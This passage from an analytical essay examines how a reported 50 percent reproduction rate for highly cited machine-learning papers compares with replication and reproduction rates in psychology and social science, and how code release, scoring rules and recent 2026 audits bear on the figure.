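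In the tests by Salunkhe and colleagues, failed attempts used less than a third of the allowed computing time, and nobody told the agents to return to the task. Persistence may therefore explain some of the difference between 158 out of 158 and 73 out of 400, although the papers, agents and targets also differed. Hans and Bilionis's design is a good way to test whether an agent can reproduce a given paper at all, but it can't provide a rate for any wider set because it covers only four hand-picked papers and the agent chose the targets.

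## Why the figure is not comparable with replication rates in the social sciences

The 50 percent figure for AI is not comparable with the best-known rate from another field, psychology, because the two come from different kinds of test. In the early 2010s, Brian Nosek and colleagues repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original results 39 percent of the time (New York Times, 2026). Gundersen and colleagues list this project among earlier attempts to estimate reproducibility, but it collected new data to test whether an effect recurs. The machine-learning studies mostly repeat computations on existing data, which tests whether an outsider can reproduce them.

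The psychology project's title can cause this confusion. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) uses "reproducibility" for what Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2026) call replicability in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* found that only 23 of 49 papers on large reproducibility projects clearly defined "reproducibility".

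### What new data change

Suppose a psychologist tests 60 people and finds a strong effect, partly because a few of them happened to respond unusually well. Reanalysing the same 60 records will produce the same strong effect. Testing 60 new people will usually produce a smaller one, because the first result was partly luck, and it may no longer be statistically significant. Journals add to the problem by publishing mostly significant results, which favours lucky samples.

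In the 2015 project, the average effect fell from 0.40 to 0.20 on a correlation scale, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The replications had, on average, a 92 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. If all 97 significant original effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 replications should have been significant, but only 35 were. Some real effects were probably smaller than reported and therefore harder to detect, and Holzmeister and colleagues think the samples were too small to allow for this.

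Reproduction is an easier test than replication, so the same set of papers should normally have a higher reproduction rate. A 50 percent reproduction rate in AI isn't better than a 39 percent replication rate in psychology, but it isn't clearly worse either, because the two projects treated unfinished work differently. The psychologists left 13 unfinished replications out of their denominator, while Gundersen's team counted its five papers with No Result as not reproduced. Without those five, the AI rate is 65 percent.

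The 39 percent figure also combines subfields of psychology with very different rates. Judged by statistical significance, 21 of 42 effects in cognitive psychology replicated (50 percent), compared with 14 of 55 in social psychology (25 percent). The match between the cognitive psychology rate and the rate for highly cited AI papers is a coincidence.

### How SCORE chose papers and claims

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, later funded SCORE, a much larger project that tested whether people or software could predict which published claims would hold up. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the project's replications.

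The team chose 62 well-known journals in fields from economics to education. It then randomly drew 3,900 papers published from 2009 to 2018, sampling within each journal and year, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Coders picked one claim from most papers and several from 200. Each claim chosen for replication had to be a positive result backed by a statistical test.

The initial sample was random, but research teams then took on the papers for which they had the time, money and expertise. They started work on 198 papers and finished 164, covering 274 claims in 54 journals. Psychology accounted for 24 percent of the sampled papers and 35 percent of the finished ones. As in the 2015 project, the replication rates exclude unfinished attempts.

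Independent reviewers checked each team's plan, as did an original author if one was willing. The team then registered the plan publicly before starting. For 98 papers the teams collected new data, and for the other 66 they found existing data that the original study had not used. The two groups had similar replication rates, 48 and 51 percent.

### One set of replications, thirteen rates

The most common measure counts a claim as replicated if the new result is statistically significant and in the original direction. By this measure, 49 percent of the papers replicated, with a 95 percent interval of 44 to 55 percent. A paper with several claims is scored by the share that replicated, so two out of three counts as two thirds. Counting every claim equally raises the rate to 55 percent.

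Tyner and colleagues also applied 12 other yes-or-no measures, where the data allowed. The 13 rates range from 29 to 75 percent. Four of the measures also appear in the 2015 project:

| What counts as a successful replication | 2015 project | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Significant result in the original direction | 36% | 49% |
| Researchers' own judgement | 39% | 51% |
| Original effect lies within the replication's 95% interval | 47% | 29% |
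| Significant result when old and new data are combined | 68% | 75% |

The last measure is generous because it includes the original results, which were nearly always significant. The familiar 39 percent, in the second row, is the share of effects that the replication teams judged to have replicated.

SCORE did better than the 2015 project on significance but much worse on the measure in the third row, whether the replication's interval contained the original effect. SCORE's larger samples probably explain much of this reversal, because larger samples give narrower intervals. The median replication had 545 participants or observations in SCORE and about 70 in the 2015 project.

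Suppose the original study found a correlation of 0.25 and the replication finds 0.15. With 70 people, the replication's 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.37. It includes zero, so the replication fails the significance test, but it also includes 0.25, so the replication passes the interval test. With 545 people, the interval narrows to between 0.07 and 0.23. It now excludes both zero and 0.25, so the replication passes the significance test and fails the interval test, even though the estimated correlation is still 0.15.

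Effect sizes give more detail than a verdict on whether a study replicated. In SCORE, the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Holzmeister and colleagues prefer to summarise many studies by the average ratio of new to original effects, because the replications' statistical power doesn't directly affect it. If half of the studies replicate and keep 80 percent of their original effect, while the rest show no effect, the average ratio is 40 percent. The 50 percent replication rate alone wouldn't show that the effects that replicated had also shrunk.

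### Reproductions from the same programme

SCORE also repeated analyses on the original data, which is much closer to what Gundersen's team did. For *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues looked for the data behind 600 papers from the same 62 journals, and emailed authors when they couldn't find it. They obtained the authors' data for 146 papers (24 percent). For another 37, they found the underlying sources, which an analyst could use to try to rebuild the data set.

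Analysts assessed 553 claims from 145 papers. They called a claim precisely reproduced if every statistic matched, and approximately reproduced if every statistic was within 15 percent of the original and any p-value was within 0.05. Papers again count as fractions.

| Materials | Papers | Precise | Precise or approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83.2 | 75% | 88% |
| Authors' data only | 22.1 | 43% | 73% |
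| Data rebuilt from sources | 39.7 | 11% | 38% |
| All | 145 | 53% | 72% |

These figures come from the accepted manuscript. The New York Times reports a total of 143 papers and says about 9 percent of results were completely different when analysts used the authors' code, while the manuscript gives 12 percent. The published version may therefore differ slightly.

Having the code mattered most for matching the published numbers precisely. Without it, analysts often got close but had to guess at some step. For 63 percent of the papers with code and data, they needed to do little more than run the program.

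The 72 percent rate covers only papers that somebody could test. If papers without available data count as failures, the rate falls to 17.5 percent. Miske and colleagues consider both figures legitimate. The lower one measures how much an outsider could verify, while the higher one may be closer to the share of results that authors report accurately. The same choice lowers the rate less in the AI study, from 65 to 37 percent, because most of the sampled papers used public data.

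Miske and colleagues also scored generously when more than one team had reproduced a claim, by keeping the result closest to the original. But they counted seven papers as failures because the materials turned out to be unusable.

### Final data, raw data and other analyses

A reproduction rate can also depend on which version of the data the second team starts from. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a project by the journal *Psychological Science* and the Institute for Replication, which organises reproduction checks. Sixty-seven teams wrote reports on 64 of the 146 eligible articles from 2024 and 2025. The paper's percentages fit a total of 67 reports, so the three extra reports on articles already covered appear to count separately.

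| Starting point | Fully reproducible | Partly | Not reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final analysis data | 58.2% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| Raw data | 28.4% | 34.3% | 37.3% |

A team working from raw data must also repeat the cleaning, apply the exclusions and construct the variables. But much of the drop may be due to missing files, since final data were fully available in 50 of the 67 cases and raw data in only 31. If every full reproduction came from a case with complete data, the rates among those cases would be 78 percent for final data and 61 percent for raw data, which would narrow the gap from 30 points to 17.

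Clear documentation was also associated with reproducibility. Of the packages with a clear readme file, 87.5 percent were fully reproducible from the final data, compared with 48 percent of those with an unclear one and 50 percent of those with none. The groups are small, and careful authors probably write both better instructions and better code.

Rates are higher where journals enforce data sharing. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, 2026) covers 110 articles from 2022 and 2023 in 12 leading journals that all require authors to share data and code. Teams could reproduce the published results 85 percent of the time. The sample isn't random, since teams usually picked a paper from a shortlist, and the study calls its rate a possible "optimistic upper bound".

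The teams also tested robustness by keeping the data and changing the analysis in some reasonable way. Of the originally significant estimates, 72 percent stayed significant in the same direction. The share was 45 percent when teams changed how they measured the outcome. More experienced teams found less robustness overall. The closest equivalent in machine learning is to keep a paper's data and change the random seeds, the split or the tuning of rival methods, as Ferrari Dacrema's team did with recommender systems. Gundersen's team did not test this kind of robustness systematically.

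The 87 percent of significant estimates that held up when teams added new data is not equivalent to SCORE's 49 percent. The 87 percent is based on 370 individual reanalyses, which the teams chose themselves. Tests that add a recent survey wave to the old data also reuse some of the original evidence. SCORE left 27 such replications out of its main results because they were not independent of the original studies.

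### The nearest counterpart to the AI figure

SCORE's reproductions are the best match for the 50 percent study, because they separate papers with code from papers without it.

| Materials | AI papers reproduced at least in part | SCORE, precise or approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 86% (7 papers) | 88% |
| Data only | 33% (15 papers) | 73% |
| Data rebuilt from sources | not tested | 38% |

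With code and data, the rates are nearly identical, though seven AI papers are too few to draw a firm conclusion. The large gap is in the second row. A social scientist with the original data usually has to write a statistical analysis, whereas Gundersen's team often had to build and train a whole method, and sometimes prepare the data as well. That may be more like the work in SCORE's third row.

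The overall rates also depend on which materials were available. Code was available for 57 percent of the papers in SCORE's test but only 32 percent of those in the AI study. With the AI study's mix, SCORE's overall rate would have been about 78 percent if papers without code did as well as those in its second row, or 54 percent if they did only as well as those in its third. The 22-point gap between 50 and 72 percent could therefore be anywhere from about 4 to 28 points after this adjustment.

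The studies use different scoring rules. Gundersen's team counted a paper as reproduced if a single result matched. The *Psychological Science* project has a similar category, and its full and partial reproductions from final data add up to 91 percent. SCORE scores each paper by the share of its claims that held up. Under SCORE's rule, the AI rate is about 38 percent if papers with No Result count as zero.

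The studies also grade single results differently. Under SCORE's approximate grade, as under Raff's 10 percent rule, a score could pass even if it fell below every rival's. That result would fail in the AI study because the conclusion changes. A result with very different numbers but the same ranking would pass in the AI study and fail in SCORE.

The two projects also differed in effort, expertise and sampling. SCORE's analysts chose papers partly for their familiarity with the topic and methods, and the project asked authors for missing materials. Gundersen's students worked on unfamiliar subjects, did not ask authors for anything and stopped after 40 hours. Their papers were all highly cited, while SCORE started from a random sample. Comparing the two projects therefore can't show whether AI research is less reproducible than social science, even though both repeated work on existing data.

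A figure comparable to psychology's 39 percent would require testing the AI papers' results on new data, such as newly collected photographs for an image classifier or new film reviews for a sentiment model. None of the 22 reproductions did this.

### What AI studies could adopt

SCORE's most useful feature for AI researchers is its sampling frame, a defined list of papers from which the team draws its sample. The final sample isn't random, because only 164 of the 1,500 eligible papers were finished. But Tyner and colleagues report how many papers in each field remained at every stage, so readers can see where the sample shifted. An AI study could likewise report how many papers it drops because of closed data or expensive training. Iversen and colleagues already draw their papers at random from one conference.

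Choosing the claims in advance would prevent a team from testing whichever experiment is easiest to finish. The Open Science Collaboration normally repeated the last experiment in each article and, before collecting any data, showed the original authors the key result it planned to test. This rule leaves little room for choice, but the result may not be central to the article. SCORE's coders looked for claims in the abstract, which is probably better for AI papers, where the last experiment is often a minor variation. In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues already chose one result per paper beforehand.

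Reporting several measures together would make the meaning of "reproduced" clearer. In the invented image-classifier paper, the new method beat the older network by 92.0 to 90.6 percent on street photographs, a lead of 1.4 points. Suppose one team gets 91.5 and 90.4, and another gets 90.7 and 90.6. Both results support the original conclusion, and all four scores are within 2 percent of the published ones. But the first team's lead is 79 percent of the original, and the second team's is only 7 percent. A study that also reported each lead as a share of the original, averaged over several seeds, would show this difference.

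## How far a rate from highly cited papers extends to the field

Seven studies of machine-learning papers have produced rates from 8 to 63.5 percent:

| Study | Sample | Materials | Effort | What counted | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent study | Most cited of 2012, 2014 and 2016 | Data for all, code for seven | Up to 40 hours per paper | One completed experiment held up | 22 papers started | 50% |
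| Raff's reimplementations | His own choice | Paper, without the original code | No limit | 75% of claims held up | 255 papers | 63.5% |
| Recommender systems (2019) | All matching papers at four conference series | Code and data | 30-day wait for authors | Working code and usable data | 18 papers | 39% |
| ICML 2026 challenge | Participants' choice | Whatever agents could find | 19 days in all, no set time per paper | One claim verified | 2,226 papers | 51% |
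| SAI | All ICML 2026 orals | Public code, data and models | Automated, amount not reported | Over 80% of claims reproduced | 92 papers with at least five checkable claims | 9% |
| AuditOwl | Random draw from NeurIPS 2025 | Public code | Agent mainly read the code | Code found for every traced result | 100 papers | 8% |
| RECLAIM, most successful agent | NeurIPS 2025, in groups by materials | Data for all, code for 67 | One attempt, limited GPU time | One chosen result matched | 100 papers | 27% |

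None of the teams set out to test findings on newly collected data, and every rate depends on the testers' skill and persistence as well as on the papers. Scoring rules account for much of the variation between the rates. The two lowest rates come from rules that require all or most of a paper to be reproduced, and two of the three highest come from rules that require only one matching result.

The samples differ just as much. Raff and the challenge participants picked papers they wanted to work on, while SAI and the recommender team took every paper in a defined set. AuditOwl's papers are a random sample from one conference, so its rate is the easiest to generalise, but that rate doesn't show how often a rerun would succeed.

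Applying the 50 percent figure to the whole field requires assuming that highly cited papers resemble other papers, and that papers from 2012 to 2016 resemble current ones.

### Whether reproducible papers get more citations

Gundersen and colleagues think that selecting papers by citation probably inflated their reproduction rate, because researchers cite work they have found valuable. Their sample is far from typical, since its least cited paper had just under 300 citations, and they quote an estimate that 100 are enough to put a paper in the top 2.6 percent. If half of the papers in that top group reproduce, the rate for all papers could still be anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent, depending on how many of the other 97.4 percent reproduce. Extending the rate to the whole field therefore depends on how citations are related to reproducibility.

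Some evidence from the social sciences suggests the opposite. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, looked up the citations of 80 papers whose experiments other teams had repeated with new participants. Of these, 41 came from psychology journals, 18 from economics journals, and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. In a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, that allowed for differences between the three groups, papers that replicated had on average 153 fewer citations by the end of 2019 than papers that failed to replicate (p = 0.001), or about 16 fewer per year.

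They suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, though they did not test this explanation directly. They note that experts who bet on the outcomes predicted fairly well which findings would replicate, and that the findings the experts doubted had more citations. The estimated gap was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, and in psychology alone it was small and not significant.

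Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. He objects that Poisson regression assumes the variance of the counts equals their mean, whereas the citation counts for these papers have a mean of 438 and a variance of 504,639. With a variance that much larger, an ordinary Poisson regression makes results look far more certain than they are. However, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used robust standard errors, a common correction that doesn't require the variance to equal the mean, so this objection is weaker than Raff suggests.

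The two analyses also cover different papers. Raff found 139 in the shared data and couldn't work out how the original team had arrived at 80. According to its methods section, the 2021 article's main analysis includes only the 41 psychology papers, out of 100, on which experts had placed bets. Adding the 18 and 21 papers from the other two sets gives 80, whereas including all 100 psychology papers gives 139. Raff therefore seems to have added 59 papers from psychology, the field with the weakest relationship. That can't fully explain why the two analyses differ, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report results similar to their main ones when they include nearly all of the psychology papers.

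Raff first tried six simple regressions with different models and citation sources. None showed that failed papers had more citations, but the estimates were wildly unstable. Taken literally, one of them means that successfully repeated papers get 86 times as many citations as failed ones, which isn't credible. Raff blames the instability on pooling fields with different citation habits, and built a model that separates them:

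log μ = b + β·r.

Here μ is a paper's basic yearly citation rate, and r is 1 if the paper was successfully repeated and 0 if not. Each field has its own β and its own b, which is the field's usual level of citation. A positive β means that, within a field, papers that were successfully repeated get more citations than papers that were not. The model also lets citation rates rise or fall over ten years, and uses a negative binomial distribution, which allows the variance to exceed the mean.

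Raff found no relationship between citations and replicability in psychology, economics or social science with this model, and a positive one in medicine. He plots the values of β but doesn't print them. The model explained 41 percent of the variation in Google Scholar citations for the first three fields, compared with less than 1 percent for the best simple negative binomial regression. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* also reports that citations do not predict replicability in psychology.

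Raff then fitted a similar model to the machine-learning papers he had tried to reimplement. The ones he reproduced got more citations, as did papers with released code. This is the most direct evidence on the question, but one person chose and tested all the papers. Some well-known papers may also have been easier to reproduce because other people had already explained their algorithms.

The social-science results are less relevant to the 50 percent study because they come from tests on new data, which can show that an original result came from a lucky sample of participants. Machine learning has a partial equivalent, because a lucky random seed can produce a striking score that a second team won't match.

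Citations also tend to fall only slightly, if at all, after a paper fails to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change, and only 12 percent of the later citations they checked acknowledged the failure. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied a larger sample of 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated an average decline of 14 percent. A decline of that size would hardly change a ranking in which counts run from about 300 to more than 34,000. Gundersen's team also ranked the 2016 papers before users had had much time to discover that a method didn't work.

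Gundersen and colleagues may still be right that their rate is too high for a typical paper, but the evidence on citations is too weak to show by how much. One part of the difference, the availability of code, is easier to estimate. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. In 2014, 68 percent of the empirical papers used open data, and 11 percent had both open data and open code. This means about 16 percent of the papers with open data also had open code, compared with 32 percent in the 50 percent study. If the study's share had also been 16 percent, its reproduction rates of 86 percent with code and 33 percent without would give an overall rate of about 42 percent instead of 50.

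An earlier estimate for ordinary papers is even lower. Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018) put reproducibility at 26 percent, based on 400 randomly selected papers from two of these conferences from 2013 to 2016. But they judged the papers by their documentation and didn't rerun any experiments, so this isn't an observed success rate.

### What has changed since 2016

The field has grown since the papers in the 50 percent study came out. The five conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, according to Coakley and colleagues. Over the same period, the share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13 to 69 percent, and the share with both open code and open data rose from 11 to 64 percent. Wolter and Veeramacheneni found a similar trend in ICML papers. They counted links to code repositories that still worked in 2025 and found 12 for 2014, 42 for 2016 and 1,008 for 2024, though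 some of the older links had probably died.

During these years, four of the five conferences introduced checklists that ask authors about their code, data and settings. ICLR instead invited authors to add an optional statement on reproducibility. Coakley and colleagues fitted trend lines to the share of papers with open code before and after each change:

| Conference | Year of change | Growth before (points per year) | Growth after (points per year) |
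|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2019 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| AAAI | 2021 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| IJCAI | 2021 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| ICLR | 2022 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| ICML | 2023 | 5.7 | 1.4 |

Code release was already spreading quickly before the checklists, and it didn't speed up much afterwards at any conference. The checklists may still have had an effect, since growth has to slow down as the share approaches 100 percent, and ICML's second trend line covers only two years. Every conference had a checklist or statement at some point, so we can't know what would have happened without one. Gundersen and colleagues cite a report by Pineau and colleagues that public code became more common when NeurIPS and ICML introduced checklists. That is compatible with these figures, since the share was rising by about five percentage points a year anyway.

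The clearest change after the introduction of a checklist was in the share of NeurIPS papers that described their hardware. That share had been growing by 0.8 points a year and then grew by 11.7. Hardware descriptions are easy to add but probably not very useful, since Gundersen and colleagues did not find computing infrastructure to be important for reproduction.

The checklists do not require authors to release code. Under the NeurIPS guidelines, reprinted in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), authors may answer "No", and a paper cannot be rejected just for lacking code unless the code is central to its contribution. Iversen and colleagues add that hardly anyone checks whether the answers are true.

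More code doesn't necessarily mean better papers or better code. Throughout the decade that Wolter and Veeramacheneni studied, only about half of ICML's repositories had a licence file. If a project has no licence, GitHub's terms let other people view and copy it on the site but not use it in other ways. 程 reports that an automated checker based on GPT-5 found 3.8 objective errors per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. Over half of the errors in the study were mathematical, and many would not affect a rerun. The increase could also reflect longer papers, but it doesn't support the idea that papers have become more reliable as code has become more common.

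Published reproductions remain rare. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) lists 16 accepted papers for its first year as an official NeurIPS track. They include Iversen's audit, which won the best paper award, and the critique of min-p sampling by Schaeffer and colleagues. Two of the 16 examine the same paper on interpreting neural networks, and another two the same paper on fairness, so the list covers even fewer originals.

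### Closed and withdrawn models

Many researchers now run experiments on large language models that companies own and offer only over the internet. Gundersen and colleagues worry that such results may be almost impossible to reproduce independently, because outsiders have neither the code nor the training data and can't investigate what causes an effect. This problem did not affect any of the 22 papers in the 50 percent study.

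A second team can at least repeat the experiment as long as the company still offers the same model. The NeurIPS guidelines, as reprinted in *AuditRepairBench* (2026), list "access to a hosted model" as one route to reproducibility, alongside detailed instructions and released models. However, four of the 168 ICML 2026 oral papers already depended on a withdrawn model when SAI audited them in July, the month of the conference. That is just 2.4 percent, but the share can only rise as companies retire more models.

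The older classification counts a paper as R4 if it shares all its data and code, even if the code mostly sends questions to a commercial model. If the company withdraws that model, nobody can rerun the experiment, but the paper stays in the group with an 86 percent reproduction rate.

Authors can reduce this problem by saving what the model wrote. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* evaluates commercial models that its authors can't redistribute, but its supplementary files include the models' answers and the scoring code. Other researchers can therefore check the scores after the models disappear, though they can't test whether the models would give similar answers again.

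A second team could also substitute an open model for the missing one, as the organisers of the ICML 2026 challenge allowed. If the result holds, the finding applies to more than one model. If it doesn't, the team can't tell whether the original result was wrong or specific to the missing model.

### Carrying the 50 percent study forward

Since code is now much more common, it's tempting to update the 50 percent figure by keeping the study's two rates and changing the mix of papers. Iversen and colleagues could retrieve code for 87 of their 100 randomly drawn NeurIPS 2025 papers. If papers with code reproduce 86 percent of the time and the rest 33 percent, the predicted rate is

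0.87 × 86 + 0.13 × 33 = 79 percent.

In a similar calculation for the five conferences, Coakley and colleagues estimate that the reproduction rate rose from 28 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. The 2024 estimate is lower than 79 percent partly because fewer of the papers they studied had code and because they assign a reproduction rate of zero to the 9 percent without open data. Leaving those papers out would raise the estimate to about 70 percent.

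Coakley and colleagues stress that they inferred these rates from documentation and did not test any papers. They kept the 86 and 33 percent figures fixed for the whole decade, so the estimated rise comes entirely from more papers sharing code and data. The estimate would show the same rise even if code had become harder to run.

The 79 percent depends on several assumptions:

- Code itself causes the gap between 86 and 33 percent. If releasing code were only a sign of careful authors, persuading everyone else to release theirs would leave the overall rate near 50 percent. In 2014, when 13 percent of papers had open code, releasing it may well have been a sign of care. It distinguishes few authors when 87 percent do it.
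- The two rates apply to ordinary papers as well as highly cited ones.
- The rates still hold about ten years later. Experiments have become more expensive, so 40 hours may not go as far as it did. Coding agents could have the opposite effect by helping a team do more in the same time.
- Every paper has usable data, and any model it relies on is still available.
- One matching experiment is enough for a paper to count as reproduced.
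- The two rates are accurate, although they come from only seven and 15 papers.

Changing a single assumption can move the prediction by many points:

| Version for NeurIPS 2025 | Calculation | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.87 × 86 + 0.13 × 33 | 79% |
| Some papers lack open data, as in 2024 | 0.81 × 86 + 0.11 × 33 | 73% |
| DeCAF counted as a paper with code | 0.87 × 75 + 0.13 × 36 | 70% |
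| Only full Successes count | 0.87 × 71 + 0.13 × 7 | 63% |

The second row uses the 2024 conference figures, in which about 93 percent of papers with code and 87 percent of those without code had open data. It counts papers without open data as not reproduced. In the third row, reclassifying one paper from 2014 lowers the prediction for 2025 by nine points.

The uncertainty from small samples is even larger. The prediction falls to 44 percent if both rates are at the lower ends of their 95 percent intervals, and rises to 92 percent if both are at the upper ends. That range accounts only for chance in the original 22 papers, not for the other assumptions.

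### Why the 2026 audits don't settle the question

All the 2026 audits in the opening table found rates well below 79 percent. But the prediction is about how often a small team with 40 hours would match at least one experiment in a paper, and none of the audits measured that.

A paper with one missing script fails AuditOwl's test but could easily have one experiment that reproduces. Similarly, 程 describes 58 of the 92 papers in the SAI audit as impossible to reproduce, but these are the papers for which SAI's system reproduced 40 percent of the claims or fewer. A paper with 30 percent of its claims reproduced would be among the 58 but would count as at least a Partial Success in the 50 percent study.

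The ICML 2026 challenge accepted a single match, and its rate was 51 percent. But it also counted papers that nobody had seriously tested and gave many papers more chances to pass, so its rate could be too low or too high for this comparison.

RECLAIM comes closer to a fair test because it separates papers by the materials available. Even when papers came with code, data and a trained model, its best agent reproduced the one chosen result for only 41 percent of them, far below 86 percent. A human team that could move on to another experiment would probably have done better, though nobody knows by how much.

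The audits therefore can't refute the 79 percent figure. They don't support it either, because all of them could have produced the same results if the true figure were 60 percent.

A direct test would apply the original time limit and scoring rule to a random sample of current papers. With 100 papers, a result of 79 percent would have a 95 percent interval of about 70 to 86 percent, which would rule out a rate of 50 percent. At 40 hours per paper, the test would take up to 4,000 hours, compared with the 708 that Gundersen's team recorded.
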